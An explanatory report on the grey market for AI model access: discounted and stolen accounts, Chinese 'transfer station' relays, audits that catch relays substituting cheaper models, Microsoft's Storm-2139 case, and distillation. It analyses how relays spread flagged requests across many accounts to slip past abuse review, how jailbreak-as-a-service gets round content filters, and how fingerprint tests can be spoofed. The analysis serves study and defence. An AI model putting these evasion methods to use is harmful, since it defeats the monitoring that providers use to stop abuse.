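Google's researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua and IT之家, which both cite a Financial Times report of September 26, 2026. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6. The 70 to 90% discounts Okta found would make the price $20 to $60. At $6 to $60 each, the 33 accounts in the example would cost about $200 to $2,000. The example's $5 account is close to the cheapest of these offers, and its $200 account costs as much as the false Canadian identity.

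But the effective price of a discounted account depends on how often the buyer has to replace it. If the provider closes each $6 account after one day, a month of use costs $180 and the discount almost disappears. A seller who guarantees free replacements takes on this risk. If the seller charges $6 for the month and pays $1 for each account, they lose money on any customer who needs more than six accounts. A seller can afford such a guarantee only if bans are infrequent or new accounts cost very little.

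If the sellers with the biggest discounts also gave the guarantees and kept them, that would be strong evidence that bans cost little to absorb. The two news reports don't establish that they did either. A guarantee from an anonymous seller may be worthless, as it would have been for the buyer of the $40 account. Some customers still seem willing to take the risk. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers of AI access who were new to the marketplaces and quickly attracted interest.

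The guarantees do show that buyers worry about bans. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, attributed them to the AI companies' monitoring. Okta also found that resellers may connect to several AI providers at once, so the service keeps running when one provider closes accounts.

Google's September 2026 report found that the average price of AI accounts on underground markets had more than doubled during the year. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that demand had risen sharply for Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. The price rise could be a success for the companies that ban accounts, since the formula requires accounts to be more expensive. Anthropic's bans also rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026.

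Stronger demand is a more likely explanation for the rise in prices than enforcement, because sales seem to have grown too. If enforcement were the main cause, one would expect sales to fall as accounts became scarce. Kasada reports that the marketplaces it watches sold an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts a day in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day in the previous quarter, while supply stayed about the same. That 640-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds because it starts from such a low figure, but ITmedia (2026) reports that Google also saw dramatic growth in the number of people looking to buy AI accounts on the forums it monitors. Google saw many more sellers as well, whereas Kasada described supply as flat, perhaps because the two companies watch different markets and Kasada's figures stop in March.

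By Kasada's figures, these marketplaces sold 3,845 paid accounts a day across all AI companies, or about 350,000 in the quarter. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, so most of the banned accounts must have come from other sources, such as free sign-ups, farms that supply a reseller privately, or ordinary users who broke a rule.

Better models are probably one reason for the stronger demand, since coding agents can now do work that hackers once had to do themselves. If the price of an account doubles but the account can do three times as much work, a given attack costs the buyer less than before.

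Some of the increase may come from a change in which accounts are for sale. Google's Jamie Collier said that private AI accounts sell for little on criminal forums but corporate ones are valuable, Infor.pl reported. If corporate accounts made up a larger share of those on sale in 2026, the average price would have risen even if no kind of account had become more expensive. The average also combines prices for chatbot and coding tool accounts.

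Demand is the best-supported explanation, though stricter enforcement may also have raised prices. Separating the two would require tracking the price of one type of account over the year and how long those accounts survived after sale. Even if enforcement caused the entire rise, the effect on a banned user would be modest. If a $5 account now costs $10, a success in the invented example costs $330 instead of $165.

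## How do reseller proxies work, and do buyers get the model they pay for?

Banned users who don't want to keep replacing accounts themselves can pay a relay, an unofficial reseller that forwards customers' requests to a closed model through accounts the reseller controls. Poison Claude and the mixers that run on stolen keys work this way. Chinese buyers call such services transfer stations (中转站), and some researchers call them shadow APIs. Customers don't have their own accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the companies have no customer accounts to close. But customers have to trust the relay to use the advertised model and keep their conversations private.

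### The route of a request

The customer pays the relay and receives a key that works only there. Most software written for an official API also works with a relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay handles each request. The relay checks the customer's key, picks a provider account from its pool, attaches that account's credential and sends the request on. It then passes the answer back and records how many tokens the customer used. If an account reaches its rate limit or stops working, the relay can switch to another.

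The relay can read the whole exchange as plain text, because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay's server, which opens a second one to the provider. This includes any code or passwords that a coding agent sends. The relay can also alter the request, the answer or the number of tokens on the bill.

| | Who sent the request | The prompt and the answer | Which model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
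| Customer | Knows | Sees its own | Sees only the name the relay reports |
| Relay | Sees the customer's network address and any payment details | Sees everything | Usually knows, unless it buys access from another reseller |
| Provider | Sees the relay's address and the pooled account | Sees whatever the relay forwards | Knows |

### What the provider can still notice

A relay sends many strangers' requests through one account, as the mixers do with stolen keys, so the provider can learn little about any one user from the account's history. If the provider bans the account, the relay moves all its users to another one, including the person who caused the ban.

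The relay can also scatter one person's requests over many accounts. Suppose a provider reviews any account that collects three flagged requests, and someone sends 30 requests that all raise a flag. On a single account, the third request triggers a review. If a relay spreads the 30 at random over 100 accounts, there is only about a 30% chance that any account receives three of them. (These numbers are invented. Other customers' flagged requests would also trigger reviews, but the reviewer wouldn't know that several people were involved.)

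A large operation can spread its traffic thinly across many accounts. In a case from the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through more than 5,000 proxy accounts, according to Blaze Media's *America's adversaries are using top American tech* (2026). That averages fewer than 60 requests per account, or about six a day, which is no more than an ordinary user might send.

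Anthropic still caught Moonshot, so scattering requests across accounts doesn't defeat all monitoring. Providers can look for similarities between accounts, and Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studied the relay trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, describes an Anthropic system called Clio that does this. Clio found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam because their prompts had a similar structure. In the distillation campaigns it exposed in February, Anthropic also found that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. Qian points out that the pattern is much fainter when someone divides a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts. A single banned user who asks a few dozen varied questions may leave no pattern.

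Scattering requests across accounts also costs the relay money. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, but the relay can lose this discount when it switches accounts. Some relay software therefore keeps a session on one account. The provider then sees the whole conversation, though it may not be able to link that conversation to the same person's next one.

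The filters that check each exchange still work through a relay if it sends the request to the advertised model. Some relays may also police their own customers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, and one of them disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused a request on safety grounds. The researchers don't know why, but an operator who loses accounts because of customers' requests has a motive to remove those customers.

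### Relays and authorised intermediaries

Many legitimate companies also act as intermediaries between users and models, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google through their cloud platforms. Routers such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single API. Qian notes that these services charge standard rates under transparent agreements, whereas transfer stations exist to get around the providers' restrictions.

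Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of "shadow API" in their audit of the market, *Real Money, Fake Models*. They counted a service only if it sold access through its own credentials or credits, did not document where it sent requests, and served regions that the official provider blocks. This excluded Microsoft's Azure, routers that disclose where they send requests, and gateways that people set up for their own keys.

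Software alone doesn't show whether a service is a relay or a legitimate gateway. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), Matt Lenhard, an engineer who first encountered this kind of fraud while working on an AI gateway, found that nearly every relay he examined used one of two open-source programs. He explains that many companies use the same programs to share their own accounts among staff and track spending. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of one of them, but this includes legitimate users and repeated downloads, so it isn't a count of relays.

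A provider may also mistake a relay for an ordinary business customer. Some resellers set up shell companies outside China, including in the United States, to get business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. Because the company is registered and the contract is real, the provider would have to detect the reselling from the account's traffic.

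### Suppliers, pools and brokers

Qian and Lenhard describe much the same supply chain in China. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, while other suppliers provide payment cards that pass foreign billing checks and phone numbers for verification texts. A pool operator combines dozens or hundreds of these accounts. The relay sells access to the pool through a Chinese-language shop with invoices and customer support, and some of its customers resell that access.

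Few participants run the whole chain, though Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a relay. When a provider shuts down one relay, the account merchants and customers remain, and Qian says suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Some suppliers now hire people to pass identity checks. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Indonesians who had opened accounts for buyers they would never meet.

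The pools use products built on the models as well as accounts at the AI developers. Much of the activity on the forum Lenhard read concerned access to coding tools and other such products. Some operators send their customers' requests through companies' support chatbots that will answer questions on any subject. The developer then sees the traffic of a legitimate business customer, much as it does with a stolen key.

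Lenhard cites a relay package that offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage, at Anthropic's official prices, for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $61, or just under 2% of the official price, so each dollar bought about $55 worth of usage. His article gives $0.13 of usage per $1 spent, which can't be right because it would make the relay almost eight times as expensive as Anthropic. He appears to have divided 425 yuan by 3,333 dollars without converting the currency.

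The corrected figure fits Lenhard's ranking of 49 relays, in which the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8% and the tenth cheapest 94.1%. Qian gives a more typical price of one yuan per dollar of usage, a discount of about 86%.

Relays can offer discounts partly by using free credit, unused quotas from other people's accounts, and corporate or educational discounts. They also split a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, since heavy use of a flat-rate plan would cost far more at API prices. A relay that charges one yuan per dollar of API usage must sell about $1,400 worth of usage to recover the $200. At the price of Lenhard's package, it would have to sell about $11,000 worth. The cheapest offers therefore probably depend on something else, such as free credit, stolen cards or a cheaper model. Qian couldn't establish what share of the accounts came from stolen cards.

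A separate group of sellers deals in credits that AI and cloud companies give startups. In *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) found brokers who buy and resell unused credits, and marketplaces where startups can list their own. Discounts on one marketplace ranged from 30 to 80%. One broker told him its account could spend $100,000 a day. The broker kept the keys and offered an address to send requests to, so its customers would be using a relay. Lenhard's rough guess is that sellers were offering tens of millions of dollars in credits.

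Some of these sellers look like ordinary software companies. One advertised a flat 40% discount, which it attributed to bulk purchasing, and offered customers a data-protection agreement. Lenhard doubts that anyone but a provider's largest customers could legitimately get such a discount. Some buyers may not realise they are using resold credits. The provider knows which startup it granted the credits to, so it can question that startup if it detects the resale.

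### Who buys, and how large is the market?

Lenhard identifies three main reasons for using relays: low prices, access from a blocked region, and distillation. Qian's list of buyers includes professors, students, hobbyists and companies that use relays in their internal software. Chinese engineers often prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in mainland China, and many of these buyers have never had an account that could be banned.

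Estimates of the market's size count different things. The headline of Markovic (2026) is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but the summary gives a figure of more than 10,800. Both figures count servers, and one business can run many. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million website visits a month, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, but that total includes repeat visits and people comparing prices. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude and other models, but its source is one occupant of the building.

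The trade is large, but none of these figures measures dangerous misuse. Nobody has published a representative sample of what relay customers ask for, and most of the demand that Qian and Lenhard describe would exist even if no provider had ever banned anyone for writing malware. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same route as a programmer in Shanghai, but gives no example of one who has. Still, a banned fraudster can use any relay that accepts everyone who pays, and ordinary customers provide the income that keeps such a relay running.

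### What the CISPA audit found

A relay can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, published the first systematic audit of this practice in March 2026. They started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects whose published code called a language-model API, 21 used at least one such relay, which the researchers call a "shadow API". The researchers then searched other code for the same services and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers revised their paper.

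The researchers tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. On each service they bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 service-model combinations, or endpoints. They sent the same questions to the official APIs for comparison. They tested no Claude models, although Claude is central to the trade Qian describes.

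The most quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal test, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services.

But this collapse affected only one of the three models given the medical test. In the first run, GPT-5-mini answered 1,005 of the 1,273 questions correctly through OpenAI's own API, and 1,017, 989 and 1,015 through the three services. DeepSeek's chat model also scored fairly close to its official results. The researchers ran the test on only three of the 17 services, though both Qian and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* report the 37% figure as the result of an audit of all 17.

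The services also differed in accuracy. On mathematics and science tests, one averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs, while the other two averaged 6.46 and 9.81 points below. The worst scored 40 points lower than the official API with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics competition.

The researchers also used known jailbreaks to measure how harmful the models' answers were. Harmfulness scores were lower through the services in some cases and higher in others. With one technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the services. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one service, which is still very low. A relay may therefore give a banned user a model that is less willing or less able to help with something harmful. A weaker model may score lower because its answers are less useful, so a lower score doesn't necessarily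 mean that the relay added safeguards.

### What a fingerprint can show

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to find out which model was answering. It sends a model carefully chosen questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and reports the known model whose numbers match most closely. The researchers extended the tool's library of known models to 60.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because their nearest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from the official version. In a trial on known models, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of cases. At that rate, testing 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average.

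Not all 11 failures look like fraud. Four endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the buyer requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller saves nothing by supplying a more expensive model. Three matched an older version of the advertised DeepSeek model or one without its extended reasoning. The other four matched small open-weight models, as one would expect if the seller were trying to cut costs.

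Even some of those four are doubtful. LLMmap's closest match for two services' GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, yet both services scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model of that size should have done much worse. LLMmap can only match an endpoint to a model in its library, and these two were far from every model there. They could have been running a model outside the library, or GPT-5 with extra instructions that changed its style. In either case, LLMmap would have detected a real difference but misidentified the model.

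A service can also pass a fingerprint test for the advertised model and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test on all three services, including those where its medical score fell sharply. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but had it reason less before answering, which would save money. The three services had almost identical scores, so they may also have shared a supplier or mishandled requests in the same way.

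A dishonest seller can also train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a method that made LLMmap misidentify the model 95% of the time with one family of models. And a relay can change its supplier after passing the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a fingerprint as evidence of a model's identity, not proof.

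### Newer tests, including Claude

Later audits confirm that some relays supply something different from the official model, while others come very close to it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a classifier that judged each answer separately. The classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 as genuine. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, four scored above 90%, including one that matched the official 97%, and the worst scored 13%.

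Wu and colleagues tested much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in 2026. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer but that several cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through every relay and compared the results with those from the official API. Accuracy on requests for Opus 5 was at least 97% through the official API but only about 41% through two of the cheap relays.

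Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheap relays are worse is suggestive but weak. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy, but their data covered only 24 endpoints from three services. Neither study chose its services at random, and Wu and colleagues left out relays without an English interface, which excludes much of the Chinese market.

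Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Six relays stood out both times, but seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model changed category. One relay that had looked normal now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes got the question right. It may have been sending some of its traffic to an older model.

This kind of partial substitution is hard to detect. In a simulation, the researchers replaced a share of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same company. The test detected the substitution in only 4% of trials when Luna gave a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it gave half. A relay could therefore save a good deal of money this way without failing the test.

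Relays can also recover part of their discount by charging for more tokens. On one short question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. They may have added a long block of hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the three, and it charged for the extra tokens. The extra tokens matter less to someone who sends long documents.

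A banned user who picks a cheap relay without checking it may well get a poor substitute for the model they wanted. If the relay supplies a small open-weight model instead, the user has paid for something anyone can download, and the ban has still kept them from the closed model. But three of the ten cheap relays and eight of the ten others passed the first round of Wu and colleagues' test. A patient buyer who compares several relays on difficult questions can probably find one that supplies the real model most of the time.

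### Who reads the prompts?

Every relay of this kind can read and store its customers' conversations because it holds them as plain text. Xie and colleagues have built a version that handles the text inside a sealed part of the processor, where the operator can't read it. Customers have to find a relay that uses such a system or rely on the operator's promise to keep their conversations private.

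Some operators misuse what they see. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, and 17 accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. One stole cryptocurrency from the researchers. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers, but they sent simple, separate requests without passwords or long histories, so there was little to steal.

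Liu and colleagues also showed how easily a customer's prompts can reach third parties whom neither the customer nor the relay chose. They set up poorly protected decoy servers and waited for strangers to use them. The decoys handled two billion tokens of traffic and exposed 99 credentials from 440 sessions with a coding agent.

It is much less clear whether relays sell their records. A coding agent's logs are valuable for training because they contain real problems, the model's attempts to solve them and signs of which attempts worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling access merely attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. She calls the systematic harvesting and sale of logs unverified, but Tom's Hardware's account of her study states as fact that the operators collect every prompt and response.

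The security company SOCRadar says that some collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, appear to come from relay logs. The uploaders don't explain how they obtained so much material, which is suspicious, but someone could also have produced it with ordinary paid accounts. To prove a sale, an investigator would need more direct evidence, such as a buyer's records or a distinctive prompt that a researcher sent through one relay and later found in a dataset.

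Low prices don't prove that a relay makes money from its logs either. Qian argues that a relay couldn't otherwise charge 5 or 10% of the official price. But Poison Claude's operators attribute similar prices to bonus credits, and a relay that runs on stolen keys pays nothing for the model.

Even an operator who doesn't sell customer data may have records that could identify a customer. Nearly all of the 17 services in the CISPA audit accepted Alipay or WeChat payments, which can usually be traced to a real person. A banned user who uses one of these services hides from Anthropic or OpenAI but gives an unknown reseller their prompts and a payment trail, which the reseller could use for blackmail or hand over to the police.

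## What do sellers of "unrestricted" access add to a resold account?

Besides a discount, some sellers advertise "unrestricted" access to a model that will supposedly answer anything. An ordinary relay can't deliver that, because the provider's model and filters still handle every request it forwards. The seller has to bypass those safeguards or use a different model that doesn't have them.

### Three products under one label

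The simplest product sold as "unrestricted" is plain access to a closed model. The seller may mean only that customers don't have to prove who they are or where they live. The model is as likely to refuse their requests for help with malware as anyone else's.

The second product, sometimes called jailbreak-as-a-service, combines access to a closed model with a way around its refusals. The customer pays for somebody else's work in finding that method, which may work for some requests and fail for others.

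The third product is a renamed open-weight model. The seller either removes the model's refusals or downloads a copy with them already removed, then presents it as a chatbot built for criminals.

If the provider closes the account behind either of the first two products, the service stops until the seller finds another account. A jailbreak seller has to keep finding both new accounts and new methods, because the provider can also block the method. When that happens, all the seller's customers lose the jailbreak at once, even if every account still works. Anthropic, for example, blocked the Fable 5 technique within about two weeks.

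A ban doesn't affect the third product, because the seller has no account with the model's developer. A court or a hosting company could take the website down, but the seller could run the same files somewhere else. But the buyer gets only what that open model can do, whatever the seller advertises.

A working jailbreak also reduces the number of accounts users lose. In the earlier invented example, a jailbreak that raised the pass rate from one in 100 to one in two would cut the average loss from 33 accounts per success to one account for every three successes. The seller can also spread the cost of finding the jailbreak over many customers. But a popular jailbreak is easier to discover, because the provider's investigators can buy it too, and hundreds of customers using it may leave a recognisable pattern.

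### Which product do buyers usually get?

Plain access is probably the most common product in the resale trade as a whole. Most of the demand Qian and Lenhard found came from people who wanted cheap access or lived in a blocked region, and didn't need a jailbreak. Google found both ordinary and jailbroken frontier models on sale at the mixers, but the reported prices don't show how many customers bought each.

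It is much less clear which model a chatbot advertised specifically to criminals usually uses. Its name doesn't help identify the model, because sellers of both jailbroken and open models have reasons to pretend that they built their own. Sellers of jailbroken models want to hide which company's accounts they are using, while sellers of open models want to charge for something that customers could download for free.

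An investigator could try to identify the model behind a chatbot with the fingerprinting tests that researchers have used on relays. But a jailbreak may add instructions that change how a model writes, which could make a closed model hard to recognise. An outage would be better evidence, because a chatbot that stopped working just after a provider revoked a set of stolen keys was probably using them. Court records can be better still, since a lawsuit may give the provider access to a seller's servers and correspondence.

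### Inside the Storm-2139 service

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes a service of the second kind. Microsoft says the case began in July 2024, when its AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the service allegedly worked. Customers ran a program on their own computers and filled in a simple form describing the picture they wanted. The program sent the request to a relay, which used a stolen key to forward it to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The relay saved the picture on a computer in Virginia and returned it to the customer.

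Microsoft alleges that the sellers also helped customers get past the safeguards, through software features for working out how to avoid the content filters and detailed instructions for making forbidden images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes this as altering the capabilities of the AI services, but the complaint describes software that manipulated the requests and replies rather than the model itself. DALL-E stayed on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft could still change the filters.

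Microsoft divides the network into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. The complaint describes six people in the first two tiers and seven users. According to the complaint, two of the six had relays designed to work with several other companies' AI services as well as Azure, and a third had a version for Google's cloud. Customers of such a relay might therefore keep access to another company's model after Microsoft revoked every stolen Azure key.

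Four of the seven users allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three accessed Microsoft's systems unlawfully, according to the complaint, but don't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. Seven users are too few to show what most customers wanted, but some seem to have used even this service for something other than forbidden images.

Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images. As one way of calculating damages, it asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or a minimum of $500,000 to $6.25 million. It says only that the stolen use would have cost more than $5,000 at normal prices.

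The number of customers is also uncertain. Microsoft published an anonymous email that its lawyers had received, which described a relay with more than 3,500 users. The sender accused other people of selling stolen Azure keys and may have had a grudge, so the figure needs corroboration.

According to the complaint, the defendants used the stolen credentials from late July until September 2024, when Microsoft stopped them by replacing the victims' keys. Microsoft could disable any one key as soon as it knew about it, but the defendants apparently continued for weeks by using others. Microsoft expected them to resume if they obtained more keys.

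### The lawsuit and where it stands

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) explains that Microsoft filed the complaint under seal, so the defendants had no public warning. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website it considered essential to the scheme, and the filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*.

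The seizure let Microsoft redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. A company spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*) that the court had also allowed Microsoft to start gathering evidence early, including from places that hosted part of the service. Microsoft says it obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction.

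Microsoft's legal claims include computer hacking, getting around copyright protections, racketeering and interfering with its customer contracts. It also makes a trademark claim, because Azure's image service adds hidden data about each picture's origin, including Microsoft's name. The company argues that anyone who finds one of the forbidden pictures could wrongly think Microsoft was behind it.

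After the seizure, people on the group's discussion channels speculated about who the defendants were and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame each other. Microsoft says these tips helped it name defendants.

On February 27, 2025, Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified a suspect in Illinois but dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft (2025) says it referred the matter in March to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

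Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions through June 2026, includes no judgment or arrest in this case, only the court-ordered seizure and the disruption of the service. The list includes later arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other groups, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results here. It is unclear from the entry whether the lawsuit is still open.

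Microsoft's account of who built, sold and used the service therefore remains an allegation. The judge's early orders gave Microsoft control of a website and access to evidence, but didn't decide whether the four named people were responsible. Microsoft is well placed to know which keys were used for which requests to its servers. Linking an online alias to a real person is harder, especially when relying on anonymous informants who were trying to shift the blame.

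Microsoft's public posts say customers had left the keys exposed online, but its complaint says the company doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all of them.

Microsoft knew which companies owned the keys, but it needed a court order, outside evidence and informants to identify the people it accused.

### Which safeguards survive resale?

After an account is resold, safeguards that depend on the content of a request keep working, but those that depend on who the customer is may fail or lead the provider to punish the wrong person.

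| Safeguard | Access through the reseller's own account | Access through a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | Still apply | Still apply |
| The provider's filters | Still apply | Still apply, with the victim's settings |
| Hidden labels showing an image's origin | Added, but the reseller may remove them | Added, but the thief may remove them |
| Review of past use | Mixes many buyers together | Mixes the thief's customers with the victim |
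| Spending or rate limit | Limits the pool, not each buyer | Uses up the victim's allowance |
| Warning email | Reaches the reseller | Reaches the victim |
| Account ban | Costs the reseller an account | Cuts off the victim too |

The table covers resellers that use the advertised model. If a reseller has substituted an open-weight model, none of the closed provider's safeguards apply.

Azure's filters check both the customer's prompt and the model's output. According to the complaint, the text filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each at one of four levels from safe to high. For DALL-E, Azure also rewrites prompts by default to make them safer. OpenAI also removed the most explicit images from the training data. Reselling access doesn't restore those images, although a model might still be able to produce something similar using what it learned from other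 data.

The Storm-2139 case is direct evidence that these safeguards apply to stolen access. Microsoft reports that the filters rejected some prompts sent with stolen keys. Users kept trying and shared ways around the filters, and some succeeded. Microsoft has since blocked the methods it found, regardless of which account uses them.

But thousands of harmful images had already got through the filters. Microsoft says users entered thousands of malicious prompts but doesn't say how many the filters blocked, so we can't tell whether the service made forbidden images easy to produce or only possible after many attempts.

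The group's software could replace the hidden labels on images with its own, but many of the original labels also survived, and Microsoft used them to trace pictures back to its service. A label can help the provider discover a theft and find the weakness that let the image through, though it can't stop anyone from making the image.

Safeguards that depend on the account did much less against this group. Azure's abuse monitoring tracks how often a customer's traffic contains harmful material and how serious it is. If staff confirm enough abuse, Microsoft normally emails the customer and gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access. That makes sense for a business whose app has attracted a few bad users, but when the key is stolen, the warning goes to a company that didn't write the prompts, and the thief's customers may keep using the key until someone disables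 it.

An account's history can help expose a theft. If a business that normally summarises invoices suddenly starts requesting pictures of celebrities, the change could alert the provider or the owner, though it may not show who is responsible. A new account bought by a reseller has no earlier activity to compare against.

### Can a hijacked account have weaker filters?

A new account normally starts with the provider's standard settings. An established business may have asked for different ones, and a thief who uses its key would probably get those settings too. Some stolen accounts would therefore be more useful to a banned user than even many free trials.

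Microsoft documents such settings. According to the complaint, Azure customers can adjust the filters for each category of content, but only trusted customers with Microsoft's approval have full control over them. Customers can also choose to receive the model's output immediately while the filters check it in the background, so a user may see harmful content before the warning arrives.

Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of conversation storage and human review if they have sensitive or legally regulated data and a low risk of misuse. If someone stole a key to an account that had opted out, Microsoft's staff would have no stored conversations to review, although the content filters could still be on.

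The complaint doesn't establish that Storm-2139 used an account with any of these exemptions. The filters rejected some prompts, so they were active on at least some of the stolen accounts. Users also tried to get around the filters, which suggests that the group didn't have a ready supply of accounts with the filters turned off.

The theft from METR illustrates the same risk but doesn't confirm it, because METR believes the thief never reached its keys to models without their usual safeguards. Neither case shows how often criminals obtain accounts with special permissions. A provider could measure this on its own service by recording the filter settings and any exemptions from monitoring for every compromised account it finds.

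## Can temporary access be turned into a lasting copy of a model's abilities?

Closing an account stops further requests, but the user keeps every answer the model has already given. An AI developer can train another model on those answers, a method called distillation, and the new model will keep working after the ban. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone the original provider has banned can download them and regain some of the abilities they lost.

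### From saved answers to a new model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. The developer prepares a large set of questions about the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. Training on the remaining questions and answers gradually adjusts the student's weights, making it more likely to produce the teacher's answers, one token at a time. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at questions it hasn't seen.

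A developer who distills a model never gets its weights, and how much the student model can learn depends on its own size and earlier training. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article that carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. But it can preserve chosen skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

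In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If OpenAI had banned the researchers after they had the answers, they could still have used them to train Qwen.

A teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Developers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer, because these show the student how to reach that answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the full reasoning from customers, and many distillers try to extract it.

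Developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the three Chinese laboratories it accused in February 2026. All three wanted Claude's skills in areas such as reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

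The Shanghai researchers used only 5,000 answers from o1, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be valuable if they were well chosen, even though they made up just under 1% of the total.

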